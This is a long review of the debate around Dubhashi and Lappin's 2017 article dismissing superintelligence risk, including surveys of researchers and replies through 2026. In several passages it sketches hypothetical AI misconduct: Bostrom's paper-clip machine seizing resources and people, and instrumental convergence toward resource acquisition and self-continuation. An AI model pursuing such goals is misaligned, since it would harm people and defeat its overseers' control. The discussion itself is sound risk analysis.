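# Reception and criticism of Devdatt Dubhashi's dismissal of superintelligence risk

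## What Dubhashi and Lappin argued, and the other skeptics of 2016 and 2017

In February 2017, two professors in Gothenburg, Sweden, published a three-page opinion article, *AI Dangers*, in *Communications of the ACM*, the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Devdatt Dubhashi taught computer science at Chalmers University of Technology, and Shalom Lappin, a computational linguist, taught at the University of Gothenburg. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) argued that superintelligent machines are a remote possibility and that the danger people actually face from AI is losing their jobs.

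In the debate Dubhashi and Lappin joined, a superintelligence is a machine that far surpasses human ability in virtually every cognitive domain. Recursive self-improvement means an AI system improving AI systems, which then make further improvements, and so on. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a process in 1965. The technological singularity is the supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that they leave human ability far behind. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

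Dubhashi and Lappin begin with an open letter of January 2015, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", in which prominent people in technology, science and AI called for research on AI's effects on society. They don't object to the letter, but they complain that the media turned it into doomsday stories. Some thinkers do believe that AI could endanger humanity, however, and Dubhashi and Lappin single out two books, *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and *Here Be Dragons* (2016) by the mathematician Olle Häggström.

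Both books discuss an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paper clips as efficiently as possible. If it became capable enough, it could adopt the sub-goal of turning every available resource, including people, into paper clips, even though nobody built it to do harm.

### The eight claims

The article moves fast, and its claims are easier to check one at a time.

1. Growth in hardware does not imply growth in AI. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had reasoned from Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, to the inevitability of superintelligence. Dubhashi and Lappin answer that the law concerns processing speed only, and that physics will end it sooner or later.
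2. Deep learning's gains came almost entirely from labelled data. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had brought dramatic improvements in recognizing speech and images, nearly all of them through supervised learning: training a model on examples that people have labelled with the right answer. Most data has no labels. Learning from it (unsupervised learning) was still a major open challenge. One branch of it now goes by the name of self-supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict parts of the raw data, such as the next word.
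3. The gains came in narrow tasks such as image recognition, and not in general learning that takes complex reasoning.
4. No learning algorithm works in a loop of recursive self-improvement.
5. Progress in AI comes in irregular and often unanticipated spurts, and has not been exponential in any meaningful sense.
6. The probability of a singularity is "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future", and most researchers at the forefront of AI think so too.
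7. AI is too immature for anyone to assess the risk credibly or to plan a response. Climate change and CRISPR gene editing are different, because scientists understand them well enough to estimate the threat, sometimes in numbers.
8. Automation could eliminate up to 50 percent of jobs in western economies such as the United States and Sweden over the next few decades.

Dubhashi and Lappin's points about chips and exponential curves weaken Kurzweil's argument but do little against Bostrom and Häggström, whose argument they themselves call "more subtle" and who need no particular growth curve. Against these two, they contend that much or all of the case for existential risk rests on "mere logical possibility". They mean that a superintelligent machine involves no contradiction, but nobody has given evidence that one is likely.

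To support this, they turn to reinforcement learning, which they consider the closest existing technology to the paper-clip machine. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns which earn the most reward. Google's DeepMind had combined it with deep learning to play Atari video games and to beat the world champion at Go. Dubhashi and Lappin report that DeepMind's own scientists and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan agree that the technology is thoroughly primitive for more complex tasks. They are equally skeptical of copying the human brain. Biologists had essentially mapped the whole nervous system of a nematode worm by 2006 but, by their account, still understood little about how it works.

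Dubhashi and Lappin object to worries about AI that are unconnected to the technology, not to safety research itself. They praise *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, for grounding its concerns in real machine-learning research and for starting a discussion of practical ways to engineer safe systems.

### What the experts thought

Many people had joined this argument by 2017. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser had been keeping a list of replies to skeptics since August 2015, titled *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (Muehlhauser 2015). The critics on it include Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker. Muehlhauser tagged each reply by topic, and six of the nine he wrote himself are tagged "timelines", the question of how soon superintelligence might arrive.

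Dubhashi and Lappin cite no survey for their claim about what most leading researchers believe. A few months earlier, Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, had tried to supply one in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016), published in *MIT Technology Review*. He criticized Bostrom's evidence about when human-level AI would arrive. Bostrom had pooled four surveys, of groups that included participants in a conference in Thessaloniki and members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and reported a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. Etzioni thought these groups were a poor sample of the field.

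In March 2016 Etzioni had the AAAI, the American association of AI researchers, write to 193 of its fellows, people with a long record of significant work. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that he asked them a single question. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we will achieve it. Eighty fellows, or 41 percent, answered.

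| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and concluded that for 92.5 percent of the respondents, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". But he granted that surveys have limited scientific value, and he counted the potential risk of superintelligence among the valid concerns about AI.

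Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published a rebuttal in the same magazine that November. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, and he objected to seeing that answer used as evidence that he saw no threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Russell (2016) point out that Etzioni never asked anyone about a threat. Bostrom had asked about one in a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would be on balance bad, or extremely bad, for humanity.

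Dafoe and Russell see no conflict between the two sets of answers about dates. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had already put a 50 percent chance of merely human-level AI more than 25 years away, and Bostrom thought they gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell write that Etzioni doesn't address the reason Bostrom's book had any impact, which is its explanation of why a superintelligent machine could do enormous harm and why work on the problem should begin well in advance. That explanation doesn't depend on the machine being close. They add that, by Etzioni's logic, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. In a short response, Etzioni left the substance of the dispute to be settled over time and apologized for having quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump.

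Dafoe and Russell have the stronger argument in this exchange. Etzioni's "more than 25 years" option covers both 2045 and 2500, so his survey does not distinguish a fellow who expects superintelligence within their students' lifetime from the one who commented "centuries most likely". Dafoe and Russell's suggested headline, that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, also overstates the data, since a person can expect something without thinking it inevitable, and 113 of the 193 fellows did not answer. The survey gives Dubhashi and Lappin decent support if "the foreseeable future" means 25 years, but it is evidence against them over a longer period, because three in four respondents expected superintelligence to arrive.

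Etzioni has since partly changed his position. In the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Separating Hype from Reality*, from 2023, he called generative AI "remarkably powerful" and a source of new threats, but still a tool with very little autonomy. In October 2026, after a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark, he agreed with Tegmark in *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni 2026) that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves and that an AI system should have no more access than its task requires.

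### Narrow machines

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, devoted an article in the same issue to the narrowness of current AI, which Dubhashi and Lappin cover in one sentence. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, Bundy (2017) thinks the singularity rests on a false picture of intelligence as a single scale, like IQ, on which each animal species has a place and AI is gradually moving up. Following the philosopher Aaron Sloman, he describes intelligence as a space with many dimensions, in which an AI system can rank very high on one and have no ability on the others. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat Garry Kasparov but could not move the pieces on a physical board. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go in March 2016 but could do nothing else. An engineer could connect many such systems to a switch that sends each task to the right one, but the result still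 could not combine several abilities at once, as people do.

Bundy thinks the danger comes from machines that are too dumb. People see a program beat every human at Go, assume it is smart in other ways, and trust such programs with tasks they can't do. A diagnosis system, for example, can then recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it wasn't designed to handle. Bundy wants designers to give each system a model of its own limits, so that it can warn users when they exceed them.

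Bundy argues that failures like these hurt individuals and not humanity, with one exception. In the 1980s he was among the computer scientists who campaigned against the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to destroy Soviet missiles from space within seconds of launch, which was too fast for a human to take part in the decision. Bundy and his colleagues thought the most likely outcome was a false alarm that started the war the system was meant to prevent. A moonrise and a flock of geese had already set off false alarms in earlier warning systems.

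Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory and whose company iRobot made the Roomba, described how observers make the same misjudgment. In an essay on seven mistakes in predicting AI, Brooks (2017) distinguishes performance from competence. If a stranger tells us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we rightly assume that she also knows roughly how far a person can throw a Frisbee and whether anyone can eat one. An image-labelling program of 2017 could produce the same caption but could not answer questions about either. Brooks writes that people who make the same assumption about the program "get things very, very wrong".

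This was correct as a description of the systems of the day, but it may not apply to Bostrom's argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, had replied to an earlier essay by Brooks that nobody was asking whether a conspiracy of Roombas and chatbots could take over the world. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, like Bostrom's book, is about systems that do not yet exist.

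Bundy's argument that intelligence has many dimensions also doesn't support his conclusion, because a machine could still beat people on every dimension, or just on the few that matter for getting its way. He grants that a machine with general intelligence is possible in principle. He doesn't expect one because he predicts that machines' areas of competence will slowly widen while their areas of dumbness shrink but never disappear. He says he has lived through too many AI hype cycles to expect more from the latest. That forecast was a reasonable judgment from experience in 2016, but it depends on how the technology develops, not on how many dimensions intelligence has.

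### Exponentials, spurts and slow factories

Brooks also criticized what he calls "exponentialism", the assumption that whatever has kept doubling will continue to double. His example is the iPod. About $400 bought 10 gigabytes of storage in 2003, 20 the next year, then 40, 80 and 160. Extending that series to 2017 gives 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone that year had 256. The doubling stopped once an iPod could hold a person's whole music collection. Moore's Law lasted fifty years because engineers could keep halving the electrical charge that represents a yes or a no and still read the answer. Brooks sees no comparable process behind new ideas in AI. He regards deep learning's success as an isolated event, thirty years in the making, and thinks more such events may come, but that no law determines how often.

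This gives reasons for Dubhashi and Lappin's claim about irregular spurts, and it is an effective answer to Kurzweil's curve. But it is hard to reconcile with their confidence that superintelligence is far away, because if breakthroughs arrive in spurts that nobody anticipates, nobody can promise that the next few will be slow to come.

Brooks had already faced this objection over his essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He told readers to relax, saying that malevolent AI was nothing to worry about for the next few hundred years and that, with spectacular luck, the next thirty might produce AI with the intentionality of a lizard. He also cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI, in which experts had done no better than anyone else, and concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". According to MIRI, Sotala commented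 that Brooks had gone straight from saying that nobody knows to making a very confident prediction of his own.

The comment fits Dubhashi and Lappin at least as well. In one paragraph they call the probability of a singularity exceedingly small and also call AI too immature for credible risk assessment. In their defence, when nobody knows how to build something, that is some reason to expect a wait, but a weak one. MIRI compares the situation to that of a well-informed person in 1850, who had fair grounds to doubt that anyone would fly a heavier-than-air machine within 60 years but no good grounds to say that it would take centuries.

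MIRI's other complaint was that Brooks had taken Bostrom to be worried about malice. Bostrom's machine is dangerous without malice because it has a goal, plans well, and treats people as resources or competition. Brooks returned to the paper clips in 2017 with a better argument. He wrote that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing the people who had set its goal, so no such program could exist. His argument assumes that a program that understood the trouble would also care about it. But a system can have an accurate model of what people want and still pursue the objective its designers gave it. Russell, whom MIRI quotes, worries about this gap: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

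Brooks adds a point about the speed of deployment that the other skeptics lack. Software companies can release new code every hour at almost no cost, and he thinks this has misled AI researchers about how quickly other technology can be deployed. Factories run on programmable logic controllers, which were introduced in 1968 to replace electromechanical relays and which engineers still program as if they were relays. On the day he wrote, Tesla was advertising for technicians to maintain them. Changing the flow of control in such a factory takes weeks of consulting and rewiring. He calls the paper-clip machine that commandeers the world's resources a "nutty fantasy" because, he says, people will be worrying about the physical wiring for decades.

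Every January, Brooks publicly scores a list of dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight that he published on 1 January 2018. None of them is about superintelligence. In the latest round, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) found that the predictions had held up pretty well and, if anything, had been too optimistic. He admitted that he had expected some next big thing in AI from 2023 on but had not guessed that it would be large language models, the networks trained on very large amounts of text that today's general-purpose AI systems build on.

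### Where they part: jobs

None of these skeptics calls superintelligence impossible. They judge from the AI systems of their time that it is distant, and they think the attention it gets would do more good elsewhere, though they disagree about where.

Dubhashi and Lappin are alarmed about employment, though they reject Bostrom's alarm about superintelligence. Relying on *The Second Machine Age* by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee and *Rise of the Robots* by Martin Ford, they say that AI is already automating a significant number of jobs, that the trend has intensified, and that it now threatens accountants and medical and legal consultants. They expect it to widen the gap in wealth between those who design, build and own the systems and everyone else. They doubt the usual reassurance that new technology creates jobs for the people it displaces, as when farm workers went into factories.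 Following Brynjolfsson and McAfee, they argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, so it affects many parts of the economy at once and leaves no form of work immune. They accept that teams of people and machines may help for a while, citing chess players who, when assisted by computers, were then stronger than any human or computer alone. But they don't think such partnerships are enough, and they want governments to plan for a major crisis of public policy.

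Etzioni spends half a sentence on jobs, in a list of valid concerns. Bundy names the automation of most employment as another potential existential threat, but he expects it to come from a coalition of narrow systems, with people needed to direct them and to step in when one meets a problem it can't handle. He calls it an open question whether that would leave everyone with satisfying work and a living income. His account also helps Dubhashi and Lappin explain how AI could be confined to narrow tasks and still threaten every kind of work, which is not obvious. A large enough collection of narrow systems might do it.

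Brooks disagrees outright. His 2017 essay opens with a news story's forecast that robots would take half of today's jobs within 10 to 20 years, and he calls the claims "ludicrous". Under the forecast, the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the United States would fall from 1 million to 50,000. Brooks pointed out that no robots were doing that work at the time and that there had been no realistic demonstrations of robots doing it. He has not softened his view since. In a 2026 essay, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that a technology needs more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale to reshape the world's economy.

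Brooks mocks a forecast close to the one Dubhashi and Lappin accept, though theirs allows "the next few decades". They could fairly answer that automation had visibly begun by 2017 and superintelligence had not. But they fault Bostrom and Häggström for not engaging with the present state of the technology, then take the 50 percent figure from "various reports" they do not name, without asking which machines would do the work.

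## Replies to the article, 2017 to 2025

Few people replied directly to Dubhashi and Lappin. Häggström, whose book they had criticized, answered on his blog the same month. A reader, M. Smith, wrote to the magazine, and four years later a critic quoted one sentence of the article to reject it. Other relevant material, mainly surveys of AI researchers and a long dispute over whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, concerns their reasoning rather than the article itself.

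### Who has to prove what

Häggström's post of 20 February 2017 responds as much to a seminar as to the article. Dubhashi and Lappin had given the seminar under the same title in May 2016 and spent much of it attacking his book and Bostrom's. As he understood them, all three agreed that superintelligence is possible in principle, so his post asks whether human technology can achieve it this century. Hypothesis H1 says that superintelligence is hard and, barring extreme luck, out of reach by 2100. Hypothesis H2 says that it is within reach by 2100 if progress continues unhampered. Häggström sees no obvious reason to favour either in advance and wants the same burden of proof for both. He complains that his colleagues took H1 as true until somebody actually builds a superintelligence, and dismissed all the evidence for H2 as "mere logical possibility". He calls this "vulgopopperianism", after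 the philosopher Karl Popper, who stressed that one non-white swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. Someone with the opposite prejudice could just as well take H2 as true until somebody proves that there is an insurmountable obstacle.

*Singularities and Cognitive Computing* (Dubhashi, 2017) was his reply, given that June at a conference in Gothenburg. Dubhashi agrees that the two hypotheses are symmetrical, but only because both are too vague for anyone to assign a meaningful probability to either. Nobody can argue about the risk from evidence, he argues, because nobody has clearly defined the phenomenon. He dismisses the surveys that Bostrom and Häggström cite because the respondents had no meaningful evidence to weigh, so their answers are "gut feelings and nothing more". If such answers do count, he adds, an AI researcher's should count for more than those of an "armchair philosopher",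 and the surveys lump the two together.

He then says what could count as evidence. Someone defending H2 could point to progress in science and engineering and to what AI can already do, while someone defending H1 could argue that some fundamental limit stands in the way. Other people have offered such arguments from computational complexity, the theory of how much computing a problem requires, but Dubhashi doesn't find them persuasive. He says similar reasoning would imply that self-driving cars could not have driven the thousands of miles they have, because closely related problems are provably intractable. Since he knows of no convincing fundamental limit, he rests his case on the state of AI in 2017, which he says was very far from what H2 requires.

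Dubhashi says Häggström assigns a prior belief of 50 percent to each hypothesis, but Häggström's post contains no such number, and he told a commenter that he had no strong opinion about which one is true. The misreading is understandable, because someone who finds neither hypothesis more plausible in advance is close to giving them even odds. The complaint about surveys is only partly right, since one of the groups Bostrom surveyed was the 100 most cited AI researchers.

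More seriously, the June paper undercuts the February article. If nobody can assign a meaningful probability to H2, nobody can call that probability "exceedingly small". Dubhashi and Lappin had also appealed to the opinion of most leading researchers, and it is hard to see why that opinion should be better than gut feeling when survey answers are not.

The claim that still holds is that the technology of 2017 was far from superintelligence. It was reasonable and doesn't depend on a numerical estimate. But it is much better evidence about 2025 than about 2100, which was 83 years away. In 1934, 83 years before 2017, there were no electronic computers from which to predict the computing of 2017.

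In the Facebook discussion that provoked Häggström's post, someone asked Dubhashi whether H2 might be improbable and still deserve attention, given the stakes. He replied sarcastically that he and Lappin also ignored the non-zero probability of a black hole appearing at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, and destroying the world. Häggström answered that physicists had published strong arguments that the CERN risk was small, and that nobody had done the same for AI. Dubhashi then asked whether one must compute the probability of every crazy scenario before saying that other things are more pressing.

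Nobody could do that, but there is a reason to single this scenario out. CERN's physicists weren't trying to make a black hole that would swallow the Earth, whereas AI researchers have been trying to build general machine intelligence since the field began. When people are working towards something and we can't say how likely it is, it seems to merit some investigation, and our uncertainty doesn't justify treating the probability as zero.

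In *AI futures*, published in the same magazine, Dubhashi (2021) reviewed books by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientists Toby Walsh and Melanie Mitchell. He sided with Walsh and Mitchell, who put superintelligence several decades away if not more, and thought Tegmark's claim that AI is a more imminent existential threat than climate change bordered on irresponsible. He was also more willing to use polls than in 2017, and preferred a poll of researchers with decades of significant work to Bostrom's.

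The review includes a skeptical forecast by Walsh that proved wrong. He had guessed that getting AlphaGo to play even chess well would take significant human effort. A year later AlphaZero, a program built on the same principles, beat the strongest chess program after four hours of playing against itself. Dubhashi remarks on "the perils of forecasting" but doesn't apply the remark to his own forecast.

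### Two letters to the editor

Communications of the ACM published Smith's letter, "Address the Consequences of AI in Advance", in March 2017. Smith objected that the articles by Bundy and by Dubhashi and Lappin both relied heavily on the point that Moore's Law has no direct relevance.

This is a slightly unfair description of Dubhashi and Lappin, because Moore's Law is only the first of their arguments and they aim it at Kurzweil. But it identifies a weakness in their argument, since they also write that a dramatic increase in processing power, together with large amounts of data, had been the driving force behind deep learning. If faster chips contributed that much to the last burst of progress, then the growth of computing power is some evidence about the next one, even though no law lets us calculate progress from computing power.

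The advice in Smith's title also follows fairly naturally from Dubhashi and Lappin's own claim about unanticipated spurts. If they are right, a government or laboratory can't count on a warning and must do some preparation before it knows whether a breakthrough is coming. They would presumably reply that AI was too immature for anyone to know what to prepare. That is a fair worry about detailed plans, but less so about research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which they praise, is itself work done in advance.

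The other letter concerned Bundy alone. Myriam Abramson of Arlington, Virginia, wrote to Communications of the ACM that four famous narrow systems do not give the full picture of AI. She pointed to deep learning's benchmark results in vision and speech, which were comparable to human performance, and thought one could imagine general intelligence emerging across networks and connected devices in the near future. She also predicted that generative adversarial learning, in which two neural networks train against each other, would reduce the need for labelled data and lead towards software that could improve itself.

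Bundy replied that the letter writer had missed his point about narrow success and that her letter illustrated it. He called artificial general intelligence a goal that "still looks distant". His reply answers most of the letter, because listing more narrow successes does not demonstrate general intelligence. But it doesn't answer her remark about labelled data, the only place where she named a mechanism. That remark also bears on Dubhashi and Lappin's argument, since the dependence on labels was one of their main reasons for doubt.

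### Whether most AI researchers agreed

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts the objections to worrying about AI into six categories and answers most of them in a few sentences. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, acknowledges that this work gives him a bias. One of the objections is that most AI researchers are not worried, and his example is Dubhashi and Lappin's sentence about researchers at the forefront. Yampolskiy replies that the objection misrepresents what researchers think and is also irrelevant, because 2 + 2 = 5 would still be wrong if every mathematician believed it.

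He cites two surveys for the first charge. One is the survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom that Etzioni had criticized. Its early dates are hard to reconcile with "exceedingly small", although they are for human-level AI, not superintelligence. The other, by Katja Grace and colleagues, came out after the article, so Dubhashi and Lappin could not have consulted it.

Some evidence also supports Dubhashi and Lappin. None of the 80 fellows who answered Etzioni's survey expected superintelligence within ten years. Yampolskiy himself quotes the report of a 2009 AAAI panel whose members were skeptical of an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. He also writes in his conclusion that AI safety began outside universities because of "skeptic attitudes from the majority of mainstream AI researchers", which is close to the claim he accuses Dubhashi and Lappin of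 inventing. Their claim was too sweeping, but it was not plainly false as a description of the mood in early 2017.

The second charge proves less than Yampolskiy wants. A vote doesn't settle a fact, but nobody in 2017 could check when superintelligence would arrive the way anyone can check a sum. So the opinion of people who know the technology is some evidence, though weak, given how poorly experts have done at predicting AI. Yampolskiy also relies on expert opinion when he defines the denial of AI risk as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus".

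Yampolskiy also returns to the burden of proof, citing Häggström's post. Häggström wanted equal treatment, but Yampolskiy puts the whole burden on developers, who must show that their systems are safe. The two positions are compatible because Häggström is asking what to believe about the year 2100, while Yampolskiy is asking who should have to produce evidence before a product goes on sale. Yampolskiy's rule does not justify concluding that superintelligence is near because nobody has shown that it isn't.

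Later surveys help separate two opinions that the article treats as one: that superintelligence is not coming soon and that it is not a serious risk. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 replies. The questionnaire defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and four of the statements are relevant to the dispute.

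| Statement | Share who agree | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

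Since 42 percent agreed with the first statement and 77 percent with the last, at least 19 percent must have agreed with both. These respondents think that AGI is too remote to worry about but that researchers should still be concerned about catastrophe. The two views are consistent, because people could also cause a catastrophe by misusing much less capable systems. The 77 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of concern about superintelligence in particular. Dubhashi might have agreed with some readings of the last statement himself, since he wrote in June 2017 that the safety of self-driving cars and other autonomous systems was worth worrying about.

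A response rate of 10 percent is low, and people who care about a subject are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers through the Cambridge fellowship where Field was based, but they made up only 9 percent of the sample. Even if all of them agreed with the last statement, leaving them out would lower the 77 percent only to about 75.

A much larger survey by AI Impacts supports the same conclusion. According to Field, roughly 40 percent of respondents saw more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes from progress in AI. That is a large minority, and 10 percent is not a small chance, though one could still say that most researchers are not very worried. Field also warns that opinion changes quickly, so results from just a few years ago may no longer hold.

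Dubhashi wanted the opinions of AI researchers to count for more than those of philosophers. Yampolskiy thinks most AI researchers are the wrong experts, and compares them to a cement specialist consulted about where to put the emergency exits. Field's survey gives Yampolskiy some support. Among the academics, 70 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that a machine with almost any goal will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as acquiring resources or keeping itself running, and the paper-clip story illustrates it. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

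That correlation could have more than one cause, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about machine learning itself, the kind of ignorance that bothered Dubhashi.

The most eminent researchers also disagree among themselves. In his June paper, Dubhashi cites a review of deep learning by three of its leaders, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton and Bengio now argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilization. LeCun, according to Field, thinks the probability is effectively zero, while Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent. Whatever "most researchers at the forefront" believed in 2017, nobody can now cite them as a single authority.

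### Whether the worry is a distraction

Dubhashi and Lappin contrast the remote danger of superintelligence with the "very real and substantive threat" to jobs. According to Häggström, at their seminar they presented concern about superintelligence as a useless distraction. Bundy likewise wrote in the line under his title that worrying about machines that are too smart "distracts us" from the danger of machines that are too dumb.

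The argument became far more common after May 2023, when many well-known AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some critics called it an industry ploy. Volunteers who had helped write the statement and collect signatures responded in Time that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. The volunteers also called the choice between present and future harms a false dichotomy, because both share root causes.

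Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to put the distraction argument in its best order before judging it. They note that skeptics had mostly made their case in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces, and that hardly any scholarly publications developed it rigorously. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

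- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate the debate about policy while they argue for regulating themselves;
- it lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
- it leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

If it does these things, the argument goes, then it distracts people from the harm that AI is doing today.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI nearly octupled from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains this better than fear of extinction does. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they have long been prominent in policy debates in other industries, where they usually play risks down. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom,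 signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and the displacement of workers. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though they grant that some trade-offs may exist.

Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark founded and which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, so readers should weigh this verdict with that in mind. The evidence is also rather thin. A governor's signatures and a steady interest in AI ethics show that present harms still get attention, but not how much they would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction. But the people who allege a distraction ought to supply that comparison, and they haven't. The philosopher David Thorstad,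 one of the critics whom Swoboda and colleagues discuss, argued in 2024 that companies use existential risk to look safety-minded and that political leaders use it to divert attention from their failures. Both claims could be true of particular companies and politicians even if the debate as a whole hasn't drawn effort away from anything.

A second argument in the same paper resembles Bundy's. It is that AI is dangerous only when combined with human failings such as carelessness, gullibility and malice, so we can prevent disaster by addressing those failings and need not spend much on superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues accept that this would prevent many serious harms, but object that the argument becomes trivial if every possible accident counts as a human failing, and that working out which failings matter most may require studying extreme scenarios. This objection does not apply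 to Bundy's proposal that AI systems should carry a model of their own limits, because that is a good idea whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

Dubhashi and Lappin's version of the distraction argument is older and simpler than the one Swoboda and colleagues criticize. It does not accuse executives of scheming to divert attention. Dubhashi and Lappin rank other dangers above superintelligence and ask governments to act on that ranking, which they could do even if superintelligence had never distracted anyone. Dubhashi's June paper adds a point about method, quoting the biologist François Jacob, who dated the beginning of modern science to the time when people exchanged general questions for more modest ones. On this view, even someone who fears superintelligence would do better to work on the failures of existing systems, because researchers can test their answers. The analysis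 of distraction does not count against this view, but the view concerns how to study the danger and gives no reason to think the danger is small.

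## The claims about AI progress, checked against the record to 2026

In June 2017 Dubhashi based his case on the state of AI at the time, and AI has changed a great deal since. Five of the claims he and Lappin had made that February can now be checked against what researchers have built or measured.

### Labelled data

Dubhashi and Lappin were right in early 2017 that machine learning still depended largely on labelled data. The best-known image recognition contest gave each program about 1.2 million photographs that people had sorted into categories. Programs could already learn something about the meanings of words from plain text, but learning from unlabelled data had produced nothing as impressive.

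Developers got around this obstacle by training neural networks to predict text. A developer shows a network the beginning of a passage, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next word. The passage contains the right answer, so nobody has to supply one. If the network gave the actual next word a probability of p, its penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training adjusts the network to lower the average penalty. Grammar, facts and the steps of an argument help to predict what comes next, so a large enough network learns some of each.

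OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, showed how far training without human labels could go. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 to predict the next item in about 300 billion words and word fragments. To turn a text predictor into a useful assistant, companies still pay people to write sample answers and rate the output, but most of the model's knowledge comes from the unlabelled text.

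Dubhashi and Lappin were correct to call unsupervised learning a major open challenge, but this was a poor reason to expect a long wait, since researchers met much of the challenge within about three years. Myriam Abramson correctly predicted in a letter to the magazine that the need for labels would shrink, although she expected a different method to reduce it.

### Narrow tasks and complex reasoning

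As Bundy had pointed out, the successful AI systems of the time could each do only one kind of task. GPT-3 could do several. Given a few English sentences with their French translations, it could translate a new sentence. Given different examples, the same network could answer questions or do simple arithmetic with no further training. But it reasoned badly, so a skeptic in 2020 could still have defended the second half of the claim, that AI had made no such progress on tasks that need complex reasoning.

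Reinforcement learning, the technique that Dubhashi and Lappin had described as thoroughly primitive for complex tasks, changed this. A developer gives a language model problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics or code that must pass a set of tests. The model writes out many attempts at each problem, step by step, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely, without anyone having to grade the steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that this method alone raised one model's score on an American mathematics competition from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. People call models trained this way reasoning models. Dubhashi and Lappin had quoted a forecast by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton that major progress would come from systems that "combine representation learning with complex reasoning", and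 reasoning models fit that forecast rather well.

By 2026 AI systems were producing new mathematics. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. He believes OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

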